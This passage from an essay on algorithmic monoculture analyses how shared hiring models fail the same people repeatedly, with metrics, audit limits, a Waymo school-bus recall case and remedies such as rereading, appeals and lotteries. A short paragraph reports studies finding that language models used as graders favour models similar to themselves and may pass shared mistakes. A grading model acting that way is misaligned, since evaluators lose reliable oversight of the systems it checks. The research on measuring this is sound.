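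Such groups can't complain merely that their error rate is high, because every imperfect model has an error rate of 100% for the group of people it gets wrong. A group's description means more than that only if it predicts mistakes about people whose results weren't used to define it. If auditors find a pattern in half of the files and it also predicts errors in the other half, they have found a foreseeable subgroup, whose members have as good a claim to a remedy as people in G. If no description predicts the errors, the victims have no complaint as a group. They can still object that every employer has rejected them for the same mistaken reason, because that complaint doesn't depend on belonging to a group.

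The members of a group that was accidental at first can also come to share a history. If M1 rejects a qualified person outside G for long enough, she will have a long gap in her career and will then belong to G. Any model that marks applicants down for career gaps will penalize her for a gap that M1's mistake caused.

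## How should an evaluation weigh correlated failures?

An employer choosing between H, M1 and M2 would probably look first at the error rate, which is lower for both models than for the human screeners. Other measures rank the three arrangements differently. For measures that need repeated decisions, the table assumes that everyone applies to the same ten employers.

| Measure | H | M1 | M2 | Best |
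|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | M1 and M2 |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 18% | 60% | M1 |
| People whom all ten employers reject | 0.001 | 999 | 996 | H |
| Homogenization ratio, ten employers | 1 | about a billion | about a billion | H |
| Error consistency between two employers (explained below) | 0 | 1 | 1 | H |

Each of the first three measures involves a judgement about what matters. The error rate counts all wrongful rejections as equally bad, no matter who receives them or how many that person has already had.

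*Worst-group error* is a system's error rate in the subgroup it serves worst, and it leaves out errors in every other subgroup. A fourth model that wrongly rejected 17.9% of all applicants would score better than M1 on this measure, even though it would wrongly reject only one fewer person in G and 792 more people outside G.

Counting the people rejected everywhere gives full weight to an applicant's first offer and none to further offers. If ten employers each accepted a different tenth of the applicants, everyone would get exactly one offer, and the employers would score perfectly on this measure despite their 90,000 wrongful rejections. Hedden and Raghavan would also object to counting people at the screening stage, because passing a screen often does an applicant little good if she doesn't get the job. They would count the people left without work, and that number is the same under every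 arrangement if employers fill a fixed number of posts.

### What is the homogenization ratio good for?

The homogenization ratio controls for accuracy by dividing the rate of shared failures by the rate that independent errors would give. That independent rate shrinks with every employer that adopts the model, so the ratio is 10 when two employers share M1 and about a billion when ten do, even though the same 999 people fail everywhere in both cases.

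A very bad system can also have a ratio of 1. If ten employers each independently rejected 90% of qualified applicants, their ratio would be as good as H's, but about 3,490 of the 10,000 applicants would get no offer.

Even the decision to divide, instead of subtracting, can reverse a result. Toups and colleagues sorted photographs of faces by how much human labellers disagreed about the emotion shown. When they divided the rate of shared failure by the rate expected from independent errors, the effect was strongest for faces that people agreed about. When they subtracted one rate from the other, it was strongest for faces that people disagreed about. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

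| | Each system's error rate | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear faces | 5% | 0.0125% | 1% | 80 | 1 point |
| Ambiguous faces | 50% | 12.5% | 30% | 2.4 | 17.5 points |

The ratio works best for comparing arrangements with the same error rates and the same number of decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues made nearly that comparison in 2022, between models trained on shared data and models trained on separate data. In such a comparison, a higher ratio means that more people fail everywhere, and it suggests that the shared data is a cause. But an employer choosing between H and M1 is comparing systems with different error rates, so it needs the systemic failure rate, which reflects both the number of mistakes and how concentrated they are.

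### Measuring whether two systems make the same mistakes

It is often easier to compare two judges at a time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure called *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people. Two judges agree, in this sense, when both are right about a case or both are wrong. The measure then allows for the agreement that independent judges of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

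error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two screeners under H are each right 80% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64% of applicants and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agreed on 74.4%, their error consistency would be 0.064 ÷ 0.32, or 0.2. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two judges are equally accurate, a score of 0.2 is what we would see if the second judge copied one in five of her decisions from the first and made the rest independently.

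The score is harder to interpret when the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose a human screener rejects everyone M1 rejects and as many others. Their overlap is as large as their rejection rates allow, but the error consistency is only 0.62. If only one judge is perfect, the score is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. A model can therefore seem to become less like people merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues suggest using test cases that people get right half the time, which removes this effect.

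Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. This doesn't matter in a yes-or-no decision, but it can matter in medicine. If two models give a patient different wrong diagnoses, their disagreement may prompt a doctor to look again.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency, but it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that a model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If one model puts 51% on "yes" and another puts 49%, they prefer different answers, but their observed agreement is 50%. If they put 99% and 51% on "yes", they prefer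 the same answer, but their observed agreement is still only 51%.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time, using a simpler measure.

For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency. Neither measure counts the people whom every system fails, and Chen showed that pairwise figures can't reliably predict that number. For the mathematics problems, Chen's prediction used a correlation suited to right-or-wrong data and was less than half the true figure of 5.2%. The ordinary correlation between two models' errors, which averaged 0.53, would have predicted only 0.16%.

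An organisation can also use the true figure to work out the limit on what it can gain by combining models. If it always picks one of the models' answers, by majority vote or any other method, it can't be right about a case that they all get wrong. Ten copies of M1 can therefore never be right about more than 90% of applicants.

### How much worse is it to be rejected everywhere?

To rank the arrangements by a single score, an evaluator has to decide how much concentrated failure counts. Economists call a formula that turns everybody's results into one score a *welfare function*, and many such functions give extra weight to the people who do worst. A simple one, written here as a measure of harm, adds a penalty *w* for each person whom all ten employers reject:

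harm = wrongful rejections + *w* × people rejected everywhere

H scores 20,000 and M1 scores 9,990 + 999*w*, so they are equal when *w* is about 10. Each person M1 rejects already counts ten times, once for each employer, and a penalty of 10 brings her total to 20. An evaluator who prefers H must therefore think that shutting one person out completely is worse than about 20 wrongful rejections spread among people who also get offers.

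This exchange rate depends on how independent the human screeners are. The table uses the same curve as earlier to model correlated screeners.

| Correlation between screeners' errors | People whom all ten screeners reject | Penalty above which H beats M1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 342 | 15.2 |
| 0.75 | about 1,010 | none |

In the last row, no penalty can favour the human screeners, because they make more mistakes and also shut out slightly more people.

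The penalty ignores the difference between one rejection and nine. Another function avoids this by raising each person's number of rejections to some power before adding up the results. With a power of 1, it gives the total number of mistakes, and M1 wins. With a power of 2, one person with ten rejections counts as much as 25 people with two each, and H wins with a total of 56,000 against M1's 99,900. The order changes at a power of about 1.5, where one person with ten rejections counts as much as about 12 people with two each.

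Neither function favors M1 over M2, because both ignore group membership. Suppose instead that each mistake about a person in G counts *g* times as much as a mistake about anyone else, and that each applicant gets one decision. M1 then beats M2 when *g* is above 1.007. M3, which serves G slightly better but makes 21 more mistakes in total, beats M1 when *g* is above 1.35. H beats M2 only when *g* is above 3.5, and it never beats M1.

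Some measures implicitly contain a weight like this. If an auditor averages the error rate for G with the error rate for everyone else, each person in G counts nine times as much as each person outside it. M2 then scores 32% and H 20%.

How much weight correlated failures deserve is a moral question, and an evaluator doesn't have to answer it for everyone. She can publish the weights at which the ranking of the model and the human judges changes, so that an employer, a regulator and an applicants' group can each apply their own weights.

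### Should hard cases count?

Some people are hard for any judge to assess, and it may seem unfair to blame a shared model for failing them. Toups and colleagues tested how far difficulty could explain the shared failures of commercial systems. In their model, a fraction α of cases is hard and the rest are easy. Systems make independent errors within each type, at these rates:

error rate on hard cases = (1 + Δ) × average error rate

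error rate on easy cases = (1 − αΔ ÷ (1 − α)) × average error rate

Differences in difficulty could account for the data only if about a quarter of cases were hard, with an error rate about 3.5 times the average. For three systems with an average error rate of 20%, that would mean error rates of 70% on hard cases and about 3% on easy ones. All three would fail together on 8.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% if all cases were equally hard. Toups and colleagues call such values "quite extreme" and conclude that difficulty explains only part of what they found.

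The researchers chose not to correct their main results for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one judge may be easy for another. People can easily read images that fool a classifier, so any correction would depend on whose difficulty was used. The researchers' own model assumes that every system finds the same cases hard, which could itself result from shared training data or similar designs. They add that the harm to a person whom every system fails is the same whatever the cause.

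In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that measures of correlated failure should account for question difficulty. If two good students both miss the hardest question in an exam, their shared mistake does not show that they copied from each other. The researchers reanalysed the two leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations between models, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

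But Jo and colleagues also show that the correction can hide shared errors, because evaluators usually have to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. In one experiment, the researchers trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, 40 of them random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors seemed independent, because any case that all the forests got wrong looked hard. The shared errors became visible only when the researchers added other kinds of model. The same thing happened with OpenAI's language models, whose errors seemed independent until the researchers added models from other companies.

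Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, an evaluator could classify the 999 people M1 rejects as impossible to judge and everyone else as easy. Ten copies of M1 would then show no excess correlation, even though they are the same model.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower correction. It compares how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with how often the remaining models' wrong answers to that question coincide. This accounts for especially tempting wrong options. But if most models share a misconception, it becomes part of the baseline and no longer counts as unusual.

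Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines and investigate any differences. On the larger leaderboard, they found that models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which suggests that some of the similarity is real. On the smaller one, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect their similarity.

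Whether to correct for difficulty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she wants to know how many applicants will be shut out, she shouldn't correct for it, because that would remove the people she is trying to count. If she wants to know whether shared parts caused the failures, she has to correct for it somehow.

The simplest way to choose between human judges and a model is to have both judge the same cases. The evaluator can then count the people whom the model misjudges but at least one human judge gets right. Cases that are hard for everyone won't count against the model, because the human judges will get them wrong too. In the applicant example, the count includes nearly all of the 999 people M1 misjudges, but it would be lower if the human screeners' errors were strongly correlated.

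### What can evaluators measure in practice?

Auditors can measure a subgroup's error rate only if they think to look for it. Suppose an auditor compares only men and women, and women make up half of all applicants and 800 of the 1,000 people in G, as in the earlier example. M2's error rate is then 13.3% for women and 6.6% for men. Its worst-group error seems to be 13.3%, well below H's 20%, and the auditor misses M2's 60% error rate in G.

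Looking at more groups creates the opposite problem, because some will do badly by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues tested the pymetrics posts one by one, 17.6% appeared to disadvantage Black applicants enough to concern US regulators. Correcting for the number of tests lowered this to the 10.6% given earlier. They also had to leave out posts where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so they may have missed some disadvantage.

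An error rate measured on a small group is very uncertain. If a model makes three errors about ten people, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which includes the rates for G under all three arrangements. With 30 errors about 100 people, the interval is 21% to 40%. About two dozen people from G under each arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish M2's 60% from H's 20%. Reliably distinguishing M1's 18% from H's 20% would take about 6,000 people under each, and G has only 1,000 members.

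Shared failures are even harder to estimate because they are rarer. Chen's figure of 5.2% is based on 17 of 330 problems, which gives a confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. If a test of 300 people finds nobody whom every model fails, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 people in the applicant example. Estimates of error consistency are also imprecise. Klein and colleagues found that the confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known study. When they recalculated the results of two popular benchmarks, the overall gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not statistically significant.

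An employer can test its own model but usually can't see what happens to the same applicants elsewhere. Toups and colleagues point out that no single decision-maker is responsible for failures across the whole market, so none has much reason to look for them. A vendor can see more than an employer can. Pymetrics could follow applicants between employers because each applicant had a single ID, and its records include 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. But it couldn't see what rival vendors' systems did. An outside auditor can, by sending the same test files to several vendors, as in the audit Toups and colleagues used, though test files don't show where real people apply.

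Few evaluations hold human judges to the same standard. The experiment with fictitious applications to 108 US firms is the best baseline for hiring, but its designers did not plan it for this purpose. Each application was slightly different, so Bommasani and colleagues treated two as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, sex, age group and a few other details. Some firms probably used screening algorithms, so the comparison is between many separate firms and one vendor, not between people and a model.

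Shared errors can also distort grading, because evaluators often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as graders and found that they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If the grader shares a misconception with the model it is testing, it may mark the resulting mistakes as correct, and the evaluation will miss them.

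### Do current rules look beyond one model?

The main US rules on hiring compare groups' pass rates, not how often the same person fails everywhere. The four-fifths rule compares pass rates for one job at a time. The bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools also compare pass rates. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk but sets requirements for each system separately.

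New York's rules come closest to providing the necessary data, because they let a vendor give an auditor records from several employers. If those records kept a code for each applicant, the auditor could count the people who failed repeatedly. But the city's worked example appears to merge all the records before comparing groups, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Merging can even hide ordinary discrimination. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, men and women could still have identical combined pass rates.

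US regulators also collect yearly workforce figures for every company with at least 100 employees. These are anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one employer to another. Where privacy rules prevent even anonymous tracking, Bommasani and colleagues suggest monitoring how long people's job searches last.

### What should a minimum report contain?

For people who are judged once, such as most benefit claimants, a report should give:

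- the error rates of the model and of the human judges it would replace, on the same cases;
- the error rate for each subgroup, with the number of people tested, a confidence interval and an explanation of how the evaluator chose the groups;
- the weight on the worst-served group's mistakes at which the ranking of the options would change;
- whether appeals go to the same model, since a claimant who appeals is no longer judged only once.

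For people who are judged many times, such as job applicants, it should also give:

- the number of people whom every decision-maker fails, in total and in each subgroup, with the number of decisions each person faced and a confidence interval;
- the same count for human judges, and the number of people whom the model fails everywhere but at least one human judge would pass;
- which decision-makers use the same model or supplier, and which systems the evaluator couldn't test;
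- whether the number of places is fixed, because the count of people rejected everywhere means something different if it is;
- how many scattered mistakes one complete exclusion must be worth before the ranking changes.

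## What is owed to the people a model is known to fail?

An employer that tests M2 on applicants with career gaps learns that it will wrongly reject about 600 of every 1,000 who are qualified. The employer may still have good reason to use M2, which makes half as many mistakes overall as human screeners. But the employer can't call those rejections an accident, and the rejected applicants may ask whether it is to blame and what it owes them.

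### Does foresight add blame?

The law usually judges someone who knows they will cause harm more severely than someone who only risks it. Legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined a puzzle about this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company planning a huge construction project can predict from experience that some worker will die, yet few people would call the company even negligent if it takes reasonable precautions. As in Broome's construction example, people would object far more if the company knew *which* worker would die, although in both cases it knows that its project will kill someone.

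Part of the explanation is that the first kind of knowledge can come from size alone. If each building site has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, a company with one site takes an ordinary risk. A company with 5,000 sites can be more than 99% sure that someone will die, though none of its sites is more dangerous than the single site. It would be strange if growth alone turned acceptable risks into something close to murder. In the same way, anyone who screens 10,000 qualified applicants, whether with H, M1 or M2, can be sure of wrongly rejecting some of them, so this knowledge can't be what makes M2 worse.

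The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law on civil wrongs that courts often follow, would treat knowledge of harm as intent only if the defendant was practically certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small class of people in one locality. An employer that knows which subgroup the model fails, but not which members it will harm, falls between Simons's two builders.

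| What the decision-maker knows | Risk to each person it has in mind | What it can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 workers will die | 0.1% | Improve safety generally |
| M2 wrongly rejects 60% of qualified people in G | 60% | Have people judge the files from G |
| One worker's harness is broken | Close to 100% | Keep him on the ground |

The last column matters most for blame. US courts often decide whether someone was negligent by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent, and knowing about G changes that calculation. If the employer gave 1,000 random files to human screeners instead of M2, the mistakes on those files would rise from about 100 to 200. If it gave them the 1,000 files from G, the mistakes would fall from 600 to 200. The work is the same, but the employer can direct it to G only if it knows about G. An employer that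 knows and does nothing is to blame for the 400 mistakes it could have prevented. It is harder to blame it for the other 200, since human screeners would have made as many. Knowing M1's error rate for G adds no blame of this kind, because human screeners would do slightly worse than M1.

Never testing a model is little excuse. Testing for an obvious group like G is easy, so an employer that could have found the problem is about as much at fault as one that did. An employer's reason for not acting matters too. Managers who would have fixed M2 at once if it had rejected 60% of graduates from their own universities care less than they should about people with career gaps, even if few mistakes result.

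### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a fault of this kind in a public filing to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars were designed not to block priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. It sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

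On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates were in place. According to a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted five more violations after that assurance, bringing its total to 19. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

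On 5 December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which was a formality because every car already had the new software. The company said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall filing, dated 10 December, listed 12 traffic citations that Waymo attributed to the fault, all from before 17 November, and no collisions.

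Four more violations followed, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's stated completion date for the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

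Waymo can also point to its crash record. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar pattern over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo had 4% more crashes, but its cars had driven few miles there. Its own more recent figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes.

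A fleet that does better than human drivers overall had a fault that affected children who take the school bus, a group anyone could describe in advance. Every car with the same software had that fault, just as every employer using M2 has the same blind spot.

It is less clear whether Waymo resembles M2 or M1. M2 triples the risk for people in G, but nobody has shown that Waymo makes the streets more dangerous for schoolchildren than human drivers do. Waymo's pedestrian figures don't separate children from adults. If children share in most of the 93% reduction, they may be safer among Waymo's cars even with the fault, just as people in G are slightly better off under M1 than under H. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but that crash is the subject of a separate investigation. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and, according to Waymo's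 report to NHTSA, had minor injuries.

Human drivers also pass school buses. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January in Austin. Four other vehicles drove past while the Waymo car waited, and a fifth followed it when it moved. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* gives a rough comparison in which about one in four of Austin's Waymo cars had illegally passed a school bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a family car. A fair comparison would measure how often each kind of driver fails to wait when meeting a stopped school bus.

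By mid-December at the latest, Waymo had grounds to know that its cars were still passing buses. If passengers had switched to cars with human drivers, suspending the service would have led to about 2.7 more injury crashes for every million miles switched in Austin, on Waymo's figures. A narrower precaution, such as keeping the cars away from bus stops at the start and end of the school day, would have affected far fewer miles. If this was practical, it was the equivalent of sending G's files to human screeners, and Waymo's good overall record does not justify rejecting it.

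### Are models easier to repair than people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued in a 2019 essay that *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He had studied both. He and Marianne Bertrand had to send out thousands of fictitious CVs to show that employers preferred applicants with white-sounding names, and their results didn't show how to change a recruiter's mind. He and his colleagues needed only records to find that the health-care algorithm described earlier underestimated Black patients' needs. They then showed that predicting patients' health as well as their costs would reduce the bias by 84%. A developer can repair such a model once for everybody, whereas biased judges would each need retraining. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), which he wrote with three co-authors, argues that this advantage depends on rules requiring firms to keep records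 of how they built their models and let outsiders examine them.

Waymo's record supports the argument in one respect. The first event Waymo attributes to the fault happened on 22 September, and eight weeks later all 3,067 affected cars had new software. No driving school could retrain that many people so quickly. But the fault had also arrived through an update to the whole fleet, whereas a thousand human drivers would not all start passing stopped school buses in the same month.

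The later violations raise a different problem, because the same mistake can have several causes. Waymo's correction stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of a bus's way. But no change to the rule about blocking buses would have prevented the violation on 12 January. The car had stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

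Austin's school police suggested that human drivers learn faster, but the evidence for this is weak. An assistant chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second. If only one vehicle in 263 had a violation at all, 99.6% of drivers had none that semester, so 98% is slightly worse than average. It is also unfair to treat a whole fleet as one driver with 19 offences.

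If Waymo has had no citations since March, as it claims, it seems to have largely solved the problem, in about six months instead of eight weeks. But NHTSA is counting incidents, not citations, and the months since March include a summer holiday, when few school buses run. New faults have also appeared. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

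Mullainathan's argument therefore applies to distributing a repair but not to finding the right one. An employer that corrects M2 should keep people reading G's files until tests show that the error rate in G has fallen. A better overall score wouldn't show this, because deployed systems have often improved mainly on cases that a competitor could already handle.

### When retraining can't help

A developer may also lack the data for a repair. Cohen and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a rare type of applicant, studied how far a developer can prevent *conjunctive error*, in which several models are all wrong about the same person. They proved that in the worst case only more data will reduce it. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to the rare type, the chance that a sample of *n* people contains none of them is 0.999ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 people,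 and 0.1% takes about 6,900.

An employer can't use this result to excuse M2, because G makes up a tenth of applicants and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 of them. But developers often don't sample applicants at random. Pymetrics usually trained its models on a client's own staff, and a firm that has never hired people with career gaps could add thousands of employees to the sample without learning anything about people with gaps.

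Where failures come from randomness in training, there is more hope. Cohen and colleagues consider methods with an unusual kind of stability. If a developer fixes a method's random settings and trains it on two different samples, the two models will almost always make the same prediction about any given person. Let ρ be the chance that they differ, and *q* the chance that a single training run gets the person wrong. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples,

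chance that *k* runs with fresh random settings all fail her ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* at 10% and ρ at 0.01%, at least 99% of samples would give ten employers less than a one-in-five-million chance of all rejecting her. Stability produces variety because, if the sample hardly affects the result, the random settings must determine it, and each run draws new ones.

The guarantee needs a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues conclude that if only a few employers are involved, it is usually better to train each one's model on separate data. The guarantee also excludes anyone whom a typical training run would get wrong, such as a person in G whom M2 would fail in 60% of retrainings.

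A developer with a fixed amount of data could split it in half and train two models. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that, in the worst case, a randomly chosen person is less likely to be failed by both of these models than by one model trained on all the data. The proof assumes that the models could learn some rule that judges everybody correctly. Each model also learns from half as much data, so an employer using either one may make more mistakes. Applicants would benefit from the split, while employers would bear the harm from any extra mistakes.

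### Asking people to look again

An employer can help rejected applicants even before anyone repairs M2. The table shows how several measures would work if ten employers all used M2, under the assumptions explained below. It counts only qualified applicants.

| Measure | People whom all ten employers still reject | Extra files for people to read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 996 | 0 |
| Every employer rereads all its rejections in G | 396 | 6,000 |
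| Every employer rereads a random tenth of its rejections | 433 | about 1,000 |
| The employers divide up the rejections and reread each person's file once | 199 | about 1,000 |
| Three in ten rejected people each appeal once | 757 | about 300 |
| Employers draw lots near the pass mark | 796 | 0 |
| Five employers switch to M1 | 144 to about 500 | 0 |

By rereading G's files, the employer uses what it knows about M2's weakness. The advantage is clearer when the pool also contains unqualified people, as real pools do. Suppose there are 5,000 of them, a tenth have career gaps and so belong to G, and M2 correctly rejects them all. Then 600 of the 1,100 people M2 rejects in G are qualified, compared with only 396 of the 4,896 it rejects outside G. If human screeners also wrongly pass 20% of unqualified people, rereading G's rejections would recover 480 qualified applicants and let through 100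 unqualified ones. Rereading the rest would recover 317 and let through 900, with more than four times as much work.

This measure does nothing for the 396 qualified people outside G, and it gives unqualified people in G a second chance that others don't get. It also depends on the reader's judgment. The Waymo car in Austin stopped and asked a person about a case it couldn't settle, as this remedy requires, and the person was wrong. A recruiter who sees that M2 has already rejected someone may be inclined to reject them too, so the employer should hide M2's decisions and mix in files it accepted, which adds to the reading.

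A random check works even if nobody knows whom the model fails. Suppose each of the ten employers independently sends a random tenth of M2's rejections to a human screener who errs 20% of the time. Each wrongful rejection then has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance of reversal. The chance that all ten rejections of the same person stand is 0.92¹⁰, so about 434 of every 1,000 people wrongly rejected everywhere would still have no offer. If the screeners' errors were correlated so that they all misjudged the same fifth of people, the number would rise only to 479.

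The check cuts wrongful rejections by only 8%, but it more than halves the number of people shut out, because each of them needs only one rejection reversed.

The employers could achieve more with the same number of rereadings. When each picks files independently, some people's files are reread two or three times, while about 35% are never reread. If the vendor divided the list so that each employer reread a different tenth, every file would be reread once, and only about 199 people would have no offer. The employers would have to let the vendor coordinate them, which competition lawyers might want to examine.

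### Appeals

An appeals process relies on rejected people to point out mistakes. This leaves screeners with less to read, because people who know they are unqualified may not appeal. But many people with good claims won't appeal either, perhaps because they don't know that a model rejected them or can't spare the time. The people least able to appeal may also be the ones the model serves worst. If three in ten of the people M2 wrongly rejects appeal one rejection each, and human screeners grant 80% of those appeals, 757 people still have no offer.

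EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many important, fully automated decisions. The legal scholar Aziz Huq objected to a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), partly because people are not reliably more accurate than machines or better at giving reasons. He proposed instead an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if about 70% of the people it rates as 70% likely to be qualified are in fact qualified.

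The two rights would help different people. At H's error rate, a human hearing gives any rejected person an 80% chance of success, whatever her group. A right to calibration lets her challenge the model. If a woman with a career gap proved that M2's scores were much too low for people like her, the correction would help everyone in G, including those who never complained. But she would need test results that the employer or vendor holds. And a calibrated model still makes mistakes, so the people M1 wrongly rejected might have no case even though all ten employers had turned them down.

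### Adding chance or other models

Adding randomness, as Creel and Hellman suggest, would break up repeated rejections without any rereading. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes the related argument that people who narrowly miss a cut-off often have almost as strong a claim as those who narrowly pass, and that a model's scores are too uncertain to justify always favouring those just above the cut-off. A lottery gives everyone near it some chance of being selected.

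For example, suppose 200 of the people M2 wrongly rejects score just below the pass mark, and another 200 applicants score just above it. Each employer tosses its own coin for each of these 400 people. They get five offers each on average, and each has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting none. The total number of wrongful rejections stays the same, but the number of people shut out falls from 996 to 796. The people just above the pass mark lose half their offers as a result.

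The other 796 gain nothing, because M2 scores them too low to enter the lottery. If M2 marks applicants down heavily for a career gap, most of the people in G whom it fails may be among these 796. The lottery also fails if the vendor tosses one coin per applicant and sends the result to all its customers. When people are legally entitled to a benefit and one office decides each claim once, a lottery would only change who is denied the benefit.

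Using different models can help people with very low scores. If five of the ten employers switched to M1, and the two models' errors were independent within each group, both models would reject only 144 people, 108 of them from G, because both models are worse for G. But if M1 and M2 shared failures as commercial systems do, roughly half of the 996 people might still have no offer. Employers would also have to pay for and test two models, and they would make more mistakes if M2 were less accurate than M1.

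### Compensation

Some people will still lose out despite all this, and the employer could compensate them, as Endörfer's defence of compensation suggests. Switching from H to M2 creates enough benefit to fund the payments, at least for a single decision. If a wrongful rejection costs a person $1,000, the added risk of 40 percentage points costs each person in G $400, while everyone else gains $156 on average. Paying each person in G $400 would use about $44 of the gain for each of the other applicants.

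In practice, the employer would probably pay out of what it saves by using M2, which would give it a financial reason to repair the model. It would also need to know only who belongs to G, not who could have done the job. But people in G whom M2 accepts would get $400 for no loss, and those it rejects would get $400 for a loss of $1,000. To compensate actual victims in full, the employer would have to find out which rejections were mistakes, and if it can do that in time, it should offer those people the interview instead.

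The sums also change when all ten employers use M2. Under H, a person in G could expect to get a job eventually, but under M2 she has a 60% chance of never getting one. If she never does, she loses years of wages, and no single employer owes her all of them, because each has rejected her only once. A fund that every user of the model paid into could cover such losses, but people in G would still be out of work, and the gaps in their careers would keep growing.
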